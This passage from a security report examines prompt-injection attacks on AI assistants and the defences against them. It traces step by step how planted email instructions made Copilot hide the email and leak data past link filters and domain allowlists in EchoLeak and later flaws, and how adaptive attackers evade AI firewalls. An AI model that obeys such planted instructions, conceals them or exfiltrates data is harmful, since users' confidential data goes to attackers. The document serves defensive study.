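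That difference matters more when an attacker can try many times. Suppose a well-trained model resists 99% of malicious emails. If each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But each email also gives the company a chance to notice the attack, and David C recommends logging enough to spot failed attempts while the attacker is still refining the wording. Training therefore helps most where one success does little damage. An assistant that can read every customer's record needs further limits on what it can do after reading a stranger's email.

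### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak some of that material. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published reports, without reproducing it. The attack got past several safeguards in turn.

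1. An employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with internal files. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the attacker had worded them as a normal business request to a human reader, and the classifier let them through.
2. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The owner of a web server can read any address that someone requests from it, so this address could carry data out. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
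3. An ordinary link leaks nothing until someone clicks it. The attacker therefore had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, because the employee's software loads images automatically.
4. Copilot's page was allowed to load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's server wasn't one of them. But a Microsoft Teams service was on the list, and it would fetch any address it received. It contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data.

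The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because it works without anyone opening the email or following a link, although someone does have to use Copilot.

Microsoft took almost five months to fix the flaw. Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, reports that the company first tried to block the attack's routes in each affected app. This failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many routes. Microsoft had a fix by April but held it back when its engineers found more flaws in May. It deployed the final version on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. SecurityWeek notes that Microsoft's June advisory rated the flaw critical and called it "AI command injection". Microsoft said it had no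 evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer.

Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the less common kind of link from outside content. That removes some ways of getting data out, but it doesn't let the model reliably tell instructions from data.

### New Copilot flaws in 2026

In 2026, the EchoLeak team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, found three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak* on 3 December. The researchers had AI agents write and test the malicious prompts, which makes it practical to try many versions. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Cato found that Copilot followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and that the data was then relayed by permitted Microsoft services.

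Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how the data got out in three attacks. In one, Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image. In another, Copilot created a document containing a web address, which Microsoft's background software visited. In the third, the researchers sent data to an outside server from the closed environment in which Copilot runs program code. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that, according to Microsoft's documentation, this environment blocked outgoing traffic.

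Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched the last of them on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. By early December, Microsoft had published details of only the flaw in the code environment, which it rated high severity. The public evidence for the other two comes mainly from Cato, which sells security products.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, describes another Copilot flaw, a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information. Microsoft rated it critical, recorded no exploitation and said the flaw had already been fixed. The security company Varonis, which found the flaw, named it SearchLeak. The victim had to click a link, but The Next Web explains that the link led to a real microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it.

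Researchers found all these flaws before any known theft, so the flaws show what was possible but are little evidence of how often criminals succeed, although criminals are at least trying. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the email security company Barracuda found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

### What conventional firewalls still stop

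An AI service still needs ordinary firewalls because most of the software around the model is ordinary software. Attackers can flood the service with requests, and each one that reaches the model uses expensive computing time. Before that happens, a firewall can block abusive addresses and limit how many requests each caller may send. These measures are less effective when the attacker uses thousands of addresses, and they don't account for prompt length, even though one very long prompt can use more computing time than many short ones.

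A WAF can also block known attacks on the web pages, gateways and databases around the model. Such attacks are common, and Amazon's decoys drew millions of attempts. A WAF rule that recognises an attack on a published flaw can protect a company until it can install the patch. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend checking the model's output in the same way, because an injected prompt might make the model write harmful code that another program runs. A parameterised query also protects the database here, provided the model supplies only the values and doesn't write the command.

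Closing an unused port blocks attacks through it, whatever the attacker writes. If a firewall had limited Chainstack's monitoring page to the company's own network, an outsider could not have used the page's default password. The same restriction would protect model endpoints that a company sets up for its own staff but exposes by mistake.

Limits on outgoing traffic help even after an injection succeeds. With them in place, the fraudster can get customer records only through email replies, which are slower than a bulk upload and easier for staff to review. In EchoLeak, the list of approved domains blocked the direct route to the attacker's server, and the attack worked only because the researchers found an approved service that would forward the request.

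A company can apply these limits only to traffic that passes through its own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes an attack called ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT sent a user's Gmail data out directly from OpenAI's cloud, so the user's employer could not have seen or blocked the traffic. OpenAI restricted which web addresses ChatGPT could open, but one of the ShadowLeak researchers found a way around the restriction. OpenAI fixed that flaw in December 2025.

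Providers can also overlook a route inside their own networks. OpenAI ran code for different customers in separate containers that could not contact each other, but all of them could reach the same internal server for software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that researchers at Check Point used notes on that server to pass one account's email to another, and that OpenAI has since closed the route. Anyone who draws up a list of permitted destinations therefore has to check whether each one will store the data it receives for someone else or forward it to an address the sender chooses.

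## How well do AI firewalls stop prompt injection?

A list of permitted destinations limits the damage after a model has obeyed an attacker. AI firewalls try to stop the attack earlier by judging what a prompt, a retrieved document or an answer means. According to TechTarget, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, Akamai, Check Point and many start-ups sell them. Rik Turner, an analyst quoted there, thinks many current products protect reasonably well against prompt injection but may struggle with newer kinds of attack. In published tests, the same type of filter can stop every attack or hardly any, depending mainly on whether the attacker may revise a prompt after it fails.

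### Where the filters sit

In the support assistant, an input classifier would read each email before the model does and score how closely it resembles an attack. The gateway would block any email that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more emails from honest customers. The classifier is usually a language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and it is small enough to run quickly and cheaply on every request.

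A sanitiser edits text instead of blocking it. It typically works on material the assistant has fetched, such as a web page or a database record, and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction so the assistant can still use the rest. For example, if someone has hidden an instruction in the notes on an order, the assistant can still read the delivery date.

Another design uses a second language model as a judge. The judge can receive the conversation so far and the assistant's task along with the new text, so it can detect attacks that a small classifier would miss. It is slower and costs more, and the attacker can try to mislead it because it also reads the attacker's text. A detector called DataSentinel uses this weakness by instructing a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it.

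An output filter checks the answer before the assistant sends it. It can be another language model or a few lines of code that compare the answer with a list of strings that must never leave the company, such as its API key. Commercial products often place filters at several points. Turner describes one filter for users' prompts, one for retrieved data and one for responses.

### The Generative Application Firewall

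Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose the Generative Application Firewall (GAF) to bring such filters under one set of rules. It has five layers. The network layer limits the rate of requests and blocks abusive addresses, and the access layer checks who the user is and which tools an agent may call. The syntactic layer scans for dangerous forms, such as strange encodings or database commands. The semantic layer evaluates the meaning of a single prompt, and the context layer tracks the whole conversation.

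A company can put the GAF in front of the application, between the application and the model provider, or beside each individual service. The gateway would suit the support assistant because it already handles the text in readable form. The GAF can block a request, remove part of an answer, redirect the user to a safe reply, or only alert staff. It can also cut off an answer while the model is still producing it. The paper recommends using stricter rules or human review when a detector fails or becomes too slow, rather than letting everything through.

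The authors consider the context layer the hardest to build, because it often needs another language model to read the conversation history. A Cisco study of 15 models without a firewall suggests why this layer matters. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.7% of the time, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%. Single prompts were the more successful attack against three Amazon models, so a model's score on single prompts is a poor guide to how it handles a conversation. Turner says that many current firewalls still judge each prompt separately.

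The paper also proposes rating products from one to five stars, with one star for each layer. A product needs all the lower layers to earn a higher rating. The paper reports no tests of a GAF. A five-star rating would show a buyer which kinds of control a product has, but not how many attacks they stop or how many legitimate requests they block.

### False alarms among a million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate requests. Each day, it catches 95 attacks, misses 5 and raises 9,999 false alarms. About 0.9% of its alarms (95 of 10,094) are real attacks.

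If staff spent one minute on each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the filter blocked flagged requests without review, about 10,000 honest requests a day would go unanswered. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. At a rate of 1 in 100, a company with 2,000 emails a day would get about 20 false alarms, and one employee could read them all.

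Detection and false alarms tend to rise together. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on their own attacks, which used malicious pop-ups on web pages. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 91.5% to zero on one web agent and from 87.0% to zero on another. But false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the first agent and to 76.7% on the second.

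Those false alarms came from pages where a legitimate notice had replaced the malicious pop-up text, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer. On clean pages and pages with a normal cookie banner, none of the detectors in the main comparison raised an alarm in 60 runs per agent. But 60 runs are too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, because a filter with that rate would raise no false alarms in 60 runs about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

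### A perfect score, and doubts about the test

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results for filters in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They placed two filters, both language models with fixed instructions, between an AI agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the Minimizer removes any information from the request that the user's task doesn't require. When the tool responds, the Sanitizer compares the response with the user's task and rewrites the response to leave out anything suspicious.

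The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent follows the planted instruction, and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Both are necessary because a filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

The main test was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 949 attacked cases. With GPT-4o as the agent, 57.69% of attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and none succeeded with the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer reduced the share of tasks completed without attacks from 83% to 74%, but raised the share completed under attack from 50% to 69%. With the Minimizer alone, 18% of attacks succeeded. Using it with the Sanitizer cut task completion without attacks to 58%. A conventional detector reduced attack success to 8%, but the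 agent completed only 41% of its tasks.

The paper's abstract claims perfect security on four public tests, but its own results are slightly weaker. Attack success fell from 56% to zero on one test and from 8.3% to 0.3% on another, but only from 68.75% to 16.33% on Agent Security Bench. The paper attributes the remaining successful attacks to that test's design, saying that some of its "attack" tools do nothing harmful, so there is no reason for the Sanitizer to intervene.

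They also had broader doubts about the tests. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers removed that rule, the attack success rate without any defence fell from about 74% to 9%. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Most importantly, the attacks were weak, and many followed fixed templates with conspicuous formatting that a filter could easily spot.

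The paper therefore tests a stronger, three-stage attack on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. The first stage used standard attacks, which all failed against the Sanitizer. The second used planted text disguised as trustworthy data and succeeded in 12.5% of cases. In the third, a language model that knew about the defence revised its prompts over ten rounds and succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a rival filter that also uses a language model to find and remove injections, let through 75.5%.

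The support assistant would be harder to protect than the agents in these tests. The study assumes a trusted user, and the Sanitizer uses that user's task to determine what belongs in a tool's response. When a stranger emails the support address, the task comes from the stranger. Such emails normally contain requests to look up an order, so the Sanitizer would have much less to compare those requests with.

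### Attackers who revise their prompts

An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it meets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had previously been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several automated methods to generate prompts, score them, and keep and revise the best. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

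Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time. Four of the twelve were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful prompts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate texts. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

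Training the model itself to resist injection did no better in this study. One such model let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. People were the most effective attackers. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest's participants together succeeded in all of them.

These are demanding tests. The automated attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a company does not have to reveal to outsiders. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing time, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. They warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the test conditions differed between defences.

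*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller difference. Averaged over several defences for one small model, the best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. Even these rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

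Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, automated the attacker further by training a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. This attacker had access only to the protected model's answers. The researchers trained it on 100 examples from a single set of question-answering tasks, then tested it on 13 sets, including summaries and long documents. The goal was to make a small open model add a phishing link or an advertisement to its answer, or falsely claim that the service was unavailable. Another language model judged whether the attack had worked.

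The following table gives the averages. The fixed attack combines several well-known tricks in one prompt.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Trained attacker succeeds, single try | Trained attacker succeeds at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspected injections | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
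| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| PIGuard | Blocks suspicious text | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | Blocks suspicious text | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks suspicious text | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

The filters that stopped the largest share of adaptive attacks also disrupted ordinary work the most. DataSentinel stopped about half of individual attack attempts, but the model it protected completed only 55% of its tasks even when not under attack. PIGuard hardly affected ordinary work but stopped less than a fifth of attempts.

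The model in the table was very easy to attack without a defence. GPT-5-nano was better protected, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it at most 2% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded in 24% of single tries, and in 52% after the researchers gave it more varied training.

The same method can strengthen a model. Yin and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacking model that trains alongside the models it attacks, so each side has to keep improving. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6 and reports several times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injection, with no measurable loss of ability elsewhere. The test is OpenAI's own, and it covers the model rather than a separate firewall. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to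 hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack repeated.

### How much does persistence help?

*AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026) quotes Simon Willison's remark that vendors of these filters almost always claim to catch about 95% of attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

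Independence means that the chance stays at 5% whatever happened before, which isn't true of real attacks. A filter that blocks one prompt will probably block a slightly reworded copy, so 50 similar attempts are less likely to produce a success than 50 different ones. Some targets are also harder than others. In the PISmith tests, the attacker got past DataSentinel in 52% of single tries. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise the chance well above 5%.

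*BrowseSafe++* (2026) comes close to testing the calculation directly. It protected a web-browsing agent with a detector that blocked 94.53% of the original malicious pages, then let an automated attacker revise each page up to 64 times. The attacker eventually succeeded in 93.55% of 1,024 tasks without the detector and 84.18% with it. If all 64 attempts had been independent, each with the original chance of passing, at least one page would have passed the detector in about 97% of tasks, although the agent would still have had to obey it. The simple calculation is therefore somewhat too pessimistic here, but it is a much better guide to the result than the advertised 95%.

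The user might not notice a successful attack, because the agent also finished the user's own task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in an application.

A lower chance of success per attempt makes a large difference. The same post by nate, on the blog of the gateway vendor Zuplo, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7's own defences. About 0.1% of attacks succeeded with a single attempt, and 5% to 6% succeeded with 100 adaptive attempts. If those 100 attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 10%. At 5% to 6%, an attacker has a real chance of failing altogether, which matters if each attempt also risks discovery.

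### The output filter that held

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that doesn't have to recognise attacks. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They put three made-up secrets, including an authentication token, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's safety filters. A second copy of Gemini then tried to extract the secrets, writing ten prompts per round and building on whatever had partly worked.

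The nine configurations included one with no defence and four that relied on instructions to the model, for example by ranking the system prompt above the user's text or repeating the security rules after it. A sixth screened the user's input with fixed patterns and a language model. A seventh used ordinary program code to block any answer containing part of the system prompt. The last two combined all the defences, one with this output filter and one without it.

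The researchers scored each answer by exact matching, adding 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. In the first 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly strong. In longer runs, leakage scores reached at least 0.9 in round 39 for input screening and between rounds 49 and 277 for the four defences based on instructions. These breakthroughs came suddenly, after long periods with almost no leaks. The output filter had no leaks in 500 rounds, either alone or with the other defences, and none when the researchers repeated the test. They report 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

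The layered defences without an output filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and their highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret appeared word for word in any of those answers. These defences revealed only harmless fragments of the system prompt, so they did better than the paper suggests when it concludes that only output filtering held.

The output filter's perfect score also calls for some caution, because the filter blocked exact matches and the researchers counted only exact matches as leaks. The test could hardly have found a leak unless the code had a fault. The researchers acknowledge that an answer that reworded a secret or wrote it in another encoding could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. They also saw attackers learn about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, without the model ever printing it.

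Even so, the principle works well for a secret that the company knows in advance. Its API key is one fixed string, so code can check for it, and no prompt can change that check. Keeping the key out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues recommend, would be safer still, because the model can't reveal a key it never received.

Customer records are different because the company can't block every address in its database. The assistant may need to confirm an address to the customer who lives there, so the filter would have to know who will receive the reply. Program code could check that every order number and address in a draft belongs to the account linked to the recipient's email address. This would stop the fraudster from getting another customer's address in its usual form, but it would not catch a description of her complaint or a hint about where she lives. It would also depend on the sender's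 email address being genuine.

A search for confidential strings won't catch an injection that reveals no secret, such as one that makes the assistant cancel an order or put a phishing link in a reply. A rule can remove links, but it has to cover every way of writing one, and Microsoft's rule didn't in EchoLeak. Code applies its rule every time, but someone still has to write a rule that covers the harm.

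### Higher costs and useful logs

Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but still think detectors are worth having because they are fairly easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The PISmith figures support this, with the three blocking filters reducing the fixed attack's success rate from 85% to between 12% and 25%. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, similarly found that five simple filters on small open models stopped straightforward attacks, though long prompts that led the model through a chain of reasoning consistently got past the filters.

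How much this helps depends on how many attackers adapt, and adapting is getting easier. The PISmith attacker was a small open model, and it needed 15,000 practice queries to learn how to attack one defended model. If it sent them all to a company's live service, the company would have many chances to notice. But several of the filters in these tests are free to download, so an attacker can practise against a private copy and send the company only the prompts that worked. Some of those prompts may still fail, because the company's model and system prompt will be different.

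Logs are most useful against an attacker who has to practise on the real system. They also reduce the false-alarm problem, because staff can look for senders with many alarms instead of judging each alarm separately. At the rates above, a fraudster who sends 50 malicious emails triggers about 47 alarms. An honest customer who sends as many emails has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering five or more, unless something she writes every time, such as her signature, sets off the filter.

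The company can also automatically suspend a sender after three blocked emails. A fraudster with one address then has a 14% chance of getting an email through before the suspension, compared with 92% over 50 attempts. With 17 addresses, his chance returns to about 92%, and email addresses cost almost nothing. The same limit works much better for a service that requires a login and makes new accounts hard to open.

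A log of blocked prompts doesn't include the attacks that got through. To trace those, the company has to record the emails the filter accepted and what the assistant did next. Investigators can use these records to find out whose data left and when, but the records also give an intruder another readable copy of customers' messages to steal.

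## Can an AI assistant be built so that a successful injection does little harm?

A designer can assume that some malicious text will get past the filters and that the model will obey it, and then limit what the model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to agents, which are models that, like the support assistant, can use tools. Their principle is that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's language models can meet this standard, so they propose agents that do narrower jobs.

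### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for dangerous designs. It lists three properties an agent may have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in any one session, and a new session starts with an empty context. If the job requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

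The support assistant has all three, and the fraudster uses each one. His email supplies the instructions (A), the database holds the other customer's record (B), and the reply delivers it to him (C). Meta suggests that a personal email assistant could drop A by reading mail only from trusted senders, but a support desk has to read mail from strangers. The company could drop B by letting the assistant answer only general questions, such as how returns work, and leaving order enquiries to staff. Or it could restrict C by having staff approve each reply.

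Restricting C doesn't always require a person. Meta describes a travel assistant that may open web addresses supplied by trusted sources but not ones it has built itself. That rule would have blocked the image address that carried data out in EchoLeak. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it can research a question on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

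The rule is deliberately coarse. An assistant has property B whether it can read one customer's orders or everyone's, though access to everyone's orders allows far more damage. An assistant with no private data could comply with the rule and still send phishing emails in the company's name, unless the designer counts the mailbox as a sensitive system. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

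### Six narrower designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. Each of them leaves an attacker some influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action on the menu |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
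| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the untrusted data | Corrupt values inside the program |
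| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes the answer | Affect which action the model picks, but not how it words the answer |

The influence an injection still has can be harmless. In the researchers' map-reduce example, an agent searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by planting a real invoice.

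An injection can still do serious harm even if it can't change an agent's plan. Suppose an agent plans to read an email and reply to it. Instructions in that email can't add a step to the plan, but they might make the model include other sensitive information in the reply, hidden in characters that don't show on a screen.

For a customer service chatbot, the researchers also suggest blocking access to any other customer's data for the whole session, a simple restriction applied outside the model. The support company could have ordinary software match the sender's address to an account and open only that account's orders before the model reads the email. The fraudster could then write whatever he liked without reaching anyone else's record. If the software also sent the reply to the address on file, forging a customer's address would gain him little, because the customer would receive the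 answer. This works well when each task concerns one known person, but it doesn't suit an assistant that searches an employee's whole mailbox, which contains many people's data.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is designed for those mixed cases. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and fixes a flaw in it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the flaw with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, when Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, but the reading model does, and an instruction planted in them could make it return the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker.

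CaMeL handles such a request as follows.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a program for the task in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the fact in a fixed format, such as an email address. This model has no tools.
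4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. Any value calculated from others takes on their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Here, Bob's supposed address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. A policy can let the assistant send documents to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

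The design also has a privacy benefit. The quarantined model does an easier task, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the request but not the emails or documents.

### The fraudster's email in CaMeL

CaMeL assumes that the request comes from someone trustworthy, and a support email doesn't. The company would therefore have to supply the request itself, such as "answer the next email using the order it mentions". The privileged model might turn that into this program:

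```
email = get_next_email()
number = ask_quarantined("Find the order number", email)
order = get_order(number)
reply = ask_quarantined("Answer the email", email, order)
send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=reply)
```

The fraudster's email asks for another customer's address and recent orders. The quarantined model reads the email and may obey it, but the model can't query the database, and the program contains only one lookup. But if the fraudster knows or guesses one of the other customer's order numbers, he can get the quarantined model to return that number. The program then fetches her order and puts it in the reply, without departing from the plan.

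The tags stop this at the last line. The database tags the order as readable only by the customer who placed it, and the reply carries the same tag because the model wrote it from the order. The recipient is someone else, so the policy blocks the email. This check works however the fraudster words his message, provided the developers have tagged the database correctly and written the right policy. An honest customer who writes from a new address would also get no reply until a member of staff stepped in.

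Real support emails vary more than this program allows. Some ask for refunds, and others report a change of address. The privileged model can't read the emails, so the program needs a branch for each kind of request, and the quarantined model has to sort each email into a branch. The fraudster can't add a branch, but he can get his email sorted into the refund branch, so the company still needs a rule about who may receive a refund and how much.

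### What the protection costs

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the original system completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that researchers also used to test filters. Later tests measure the drawbacks of planning ahead separately from those of the policies.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. Turning on CaMeL's policies cut the share of attempts completed from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on in the runs that finished. The task figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but they suggest a company would lose nearly half of its completed work to stop the less than 1% of these attacks that would otherwise succeed.

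The attacks that got through with the policies off are a poor guide to the risk, however. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task gave the program no reason to include the action the attacker needed. Planning ahead is usually enough to defeat such attacks. An attacker who understood the design would choose one of the other 47 combinations, such as one in which the agent already has to send money.

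Attackers can plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 malicious texts, and the success rate with it was 50.0%. CaMeL reduced the rate to 23.1% with ordinary policies and to zero in strict mode. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, as when an untrusted value determines whether the program takes a step. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

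The policies block legitimate work because many tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. A policy against using untrusted account numbers in payments also blocks this task. Garby and colleagues point to a similar system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

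Planning ahead can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial tasks. It reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A normal agent can read a database's output before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it won't see. The researchers therefore had to describe in advance the format of everything each tool returns.

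Tallam and Miller, who work at SentinelAI, also object that CaMeL is slow to run and laborious to maintain. It calls a second model, and a task that involves reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Large organisations would have to write and maintain policies for hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing programs for common requests and using ordinary code to read data that has a fixed format. Both ideas would suit a support desk, where most emails contain one of a few common requests.

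### Leaks and an attempt to close them

CaMeL's tags can miss some leaks of secret data. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that reveals whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. A variable called `rich` starts out true, and the program changes it to false if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret. If the program then sends an email only when `rich` is true, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. An outsider who can only send in text would struggle to exploit this, because the privileged model writes the program without reading that text.

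Tallam and Miller describe other side channels, which are ways to infer a secret from how a program behaves. If a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Errors and running times can also reveal information. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, although an attacker may trick the user into pasting in a malicious one. CaMeL also does not check what its answers say, so a summary can pass a planted instruction on to its reader.

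Garby and colleagues built an alternative in a small programming language of their own. They used computer-checked proofs to show that the language's tracking covers every step, including code that a model writes while the program runs. Their agent, Randori, first gets its program working in a simulation of the outside world, so error messages from real data can't influence the code. While writing the program, before it has read any untrusted data, the model may also approve particular uses of that data as exceptions, such as taking an account number from the file the user named.

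With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of attempts at the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file, so a company that automates such payments also needs a way to verify bills, such as a list of approved suppliers.

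### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, and protecting each agent separately does not fully protect the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. A user asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

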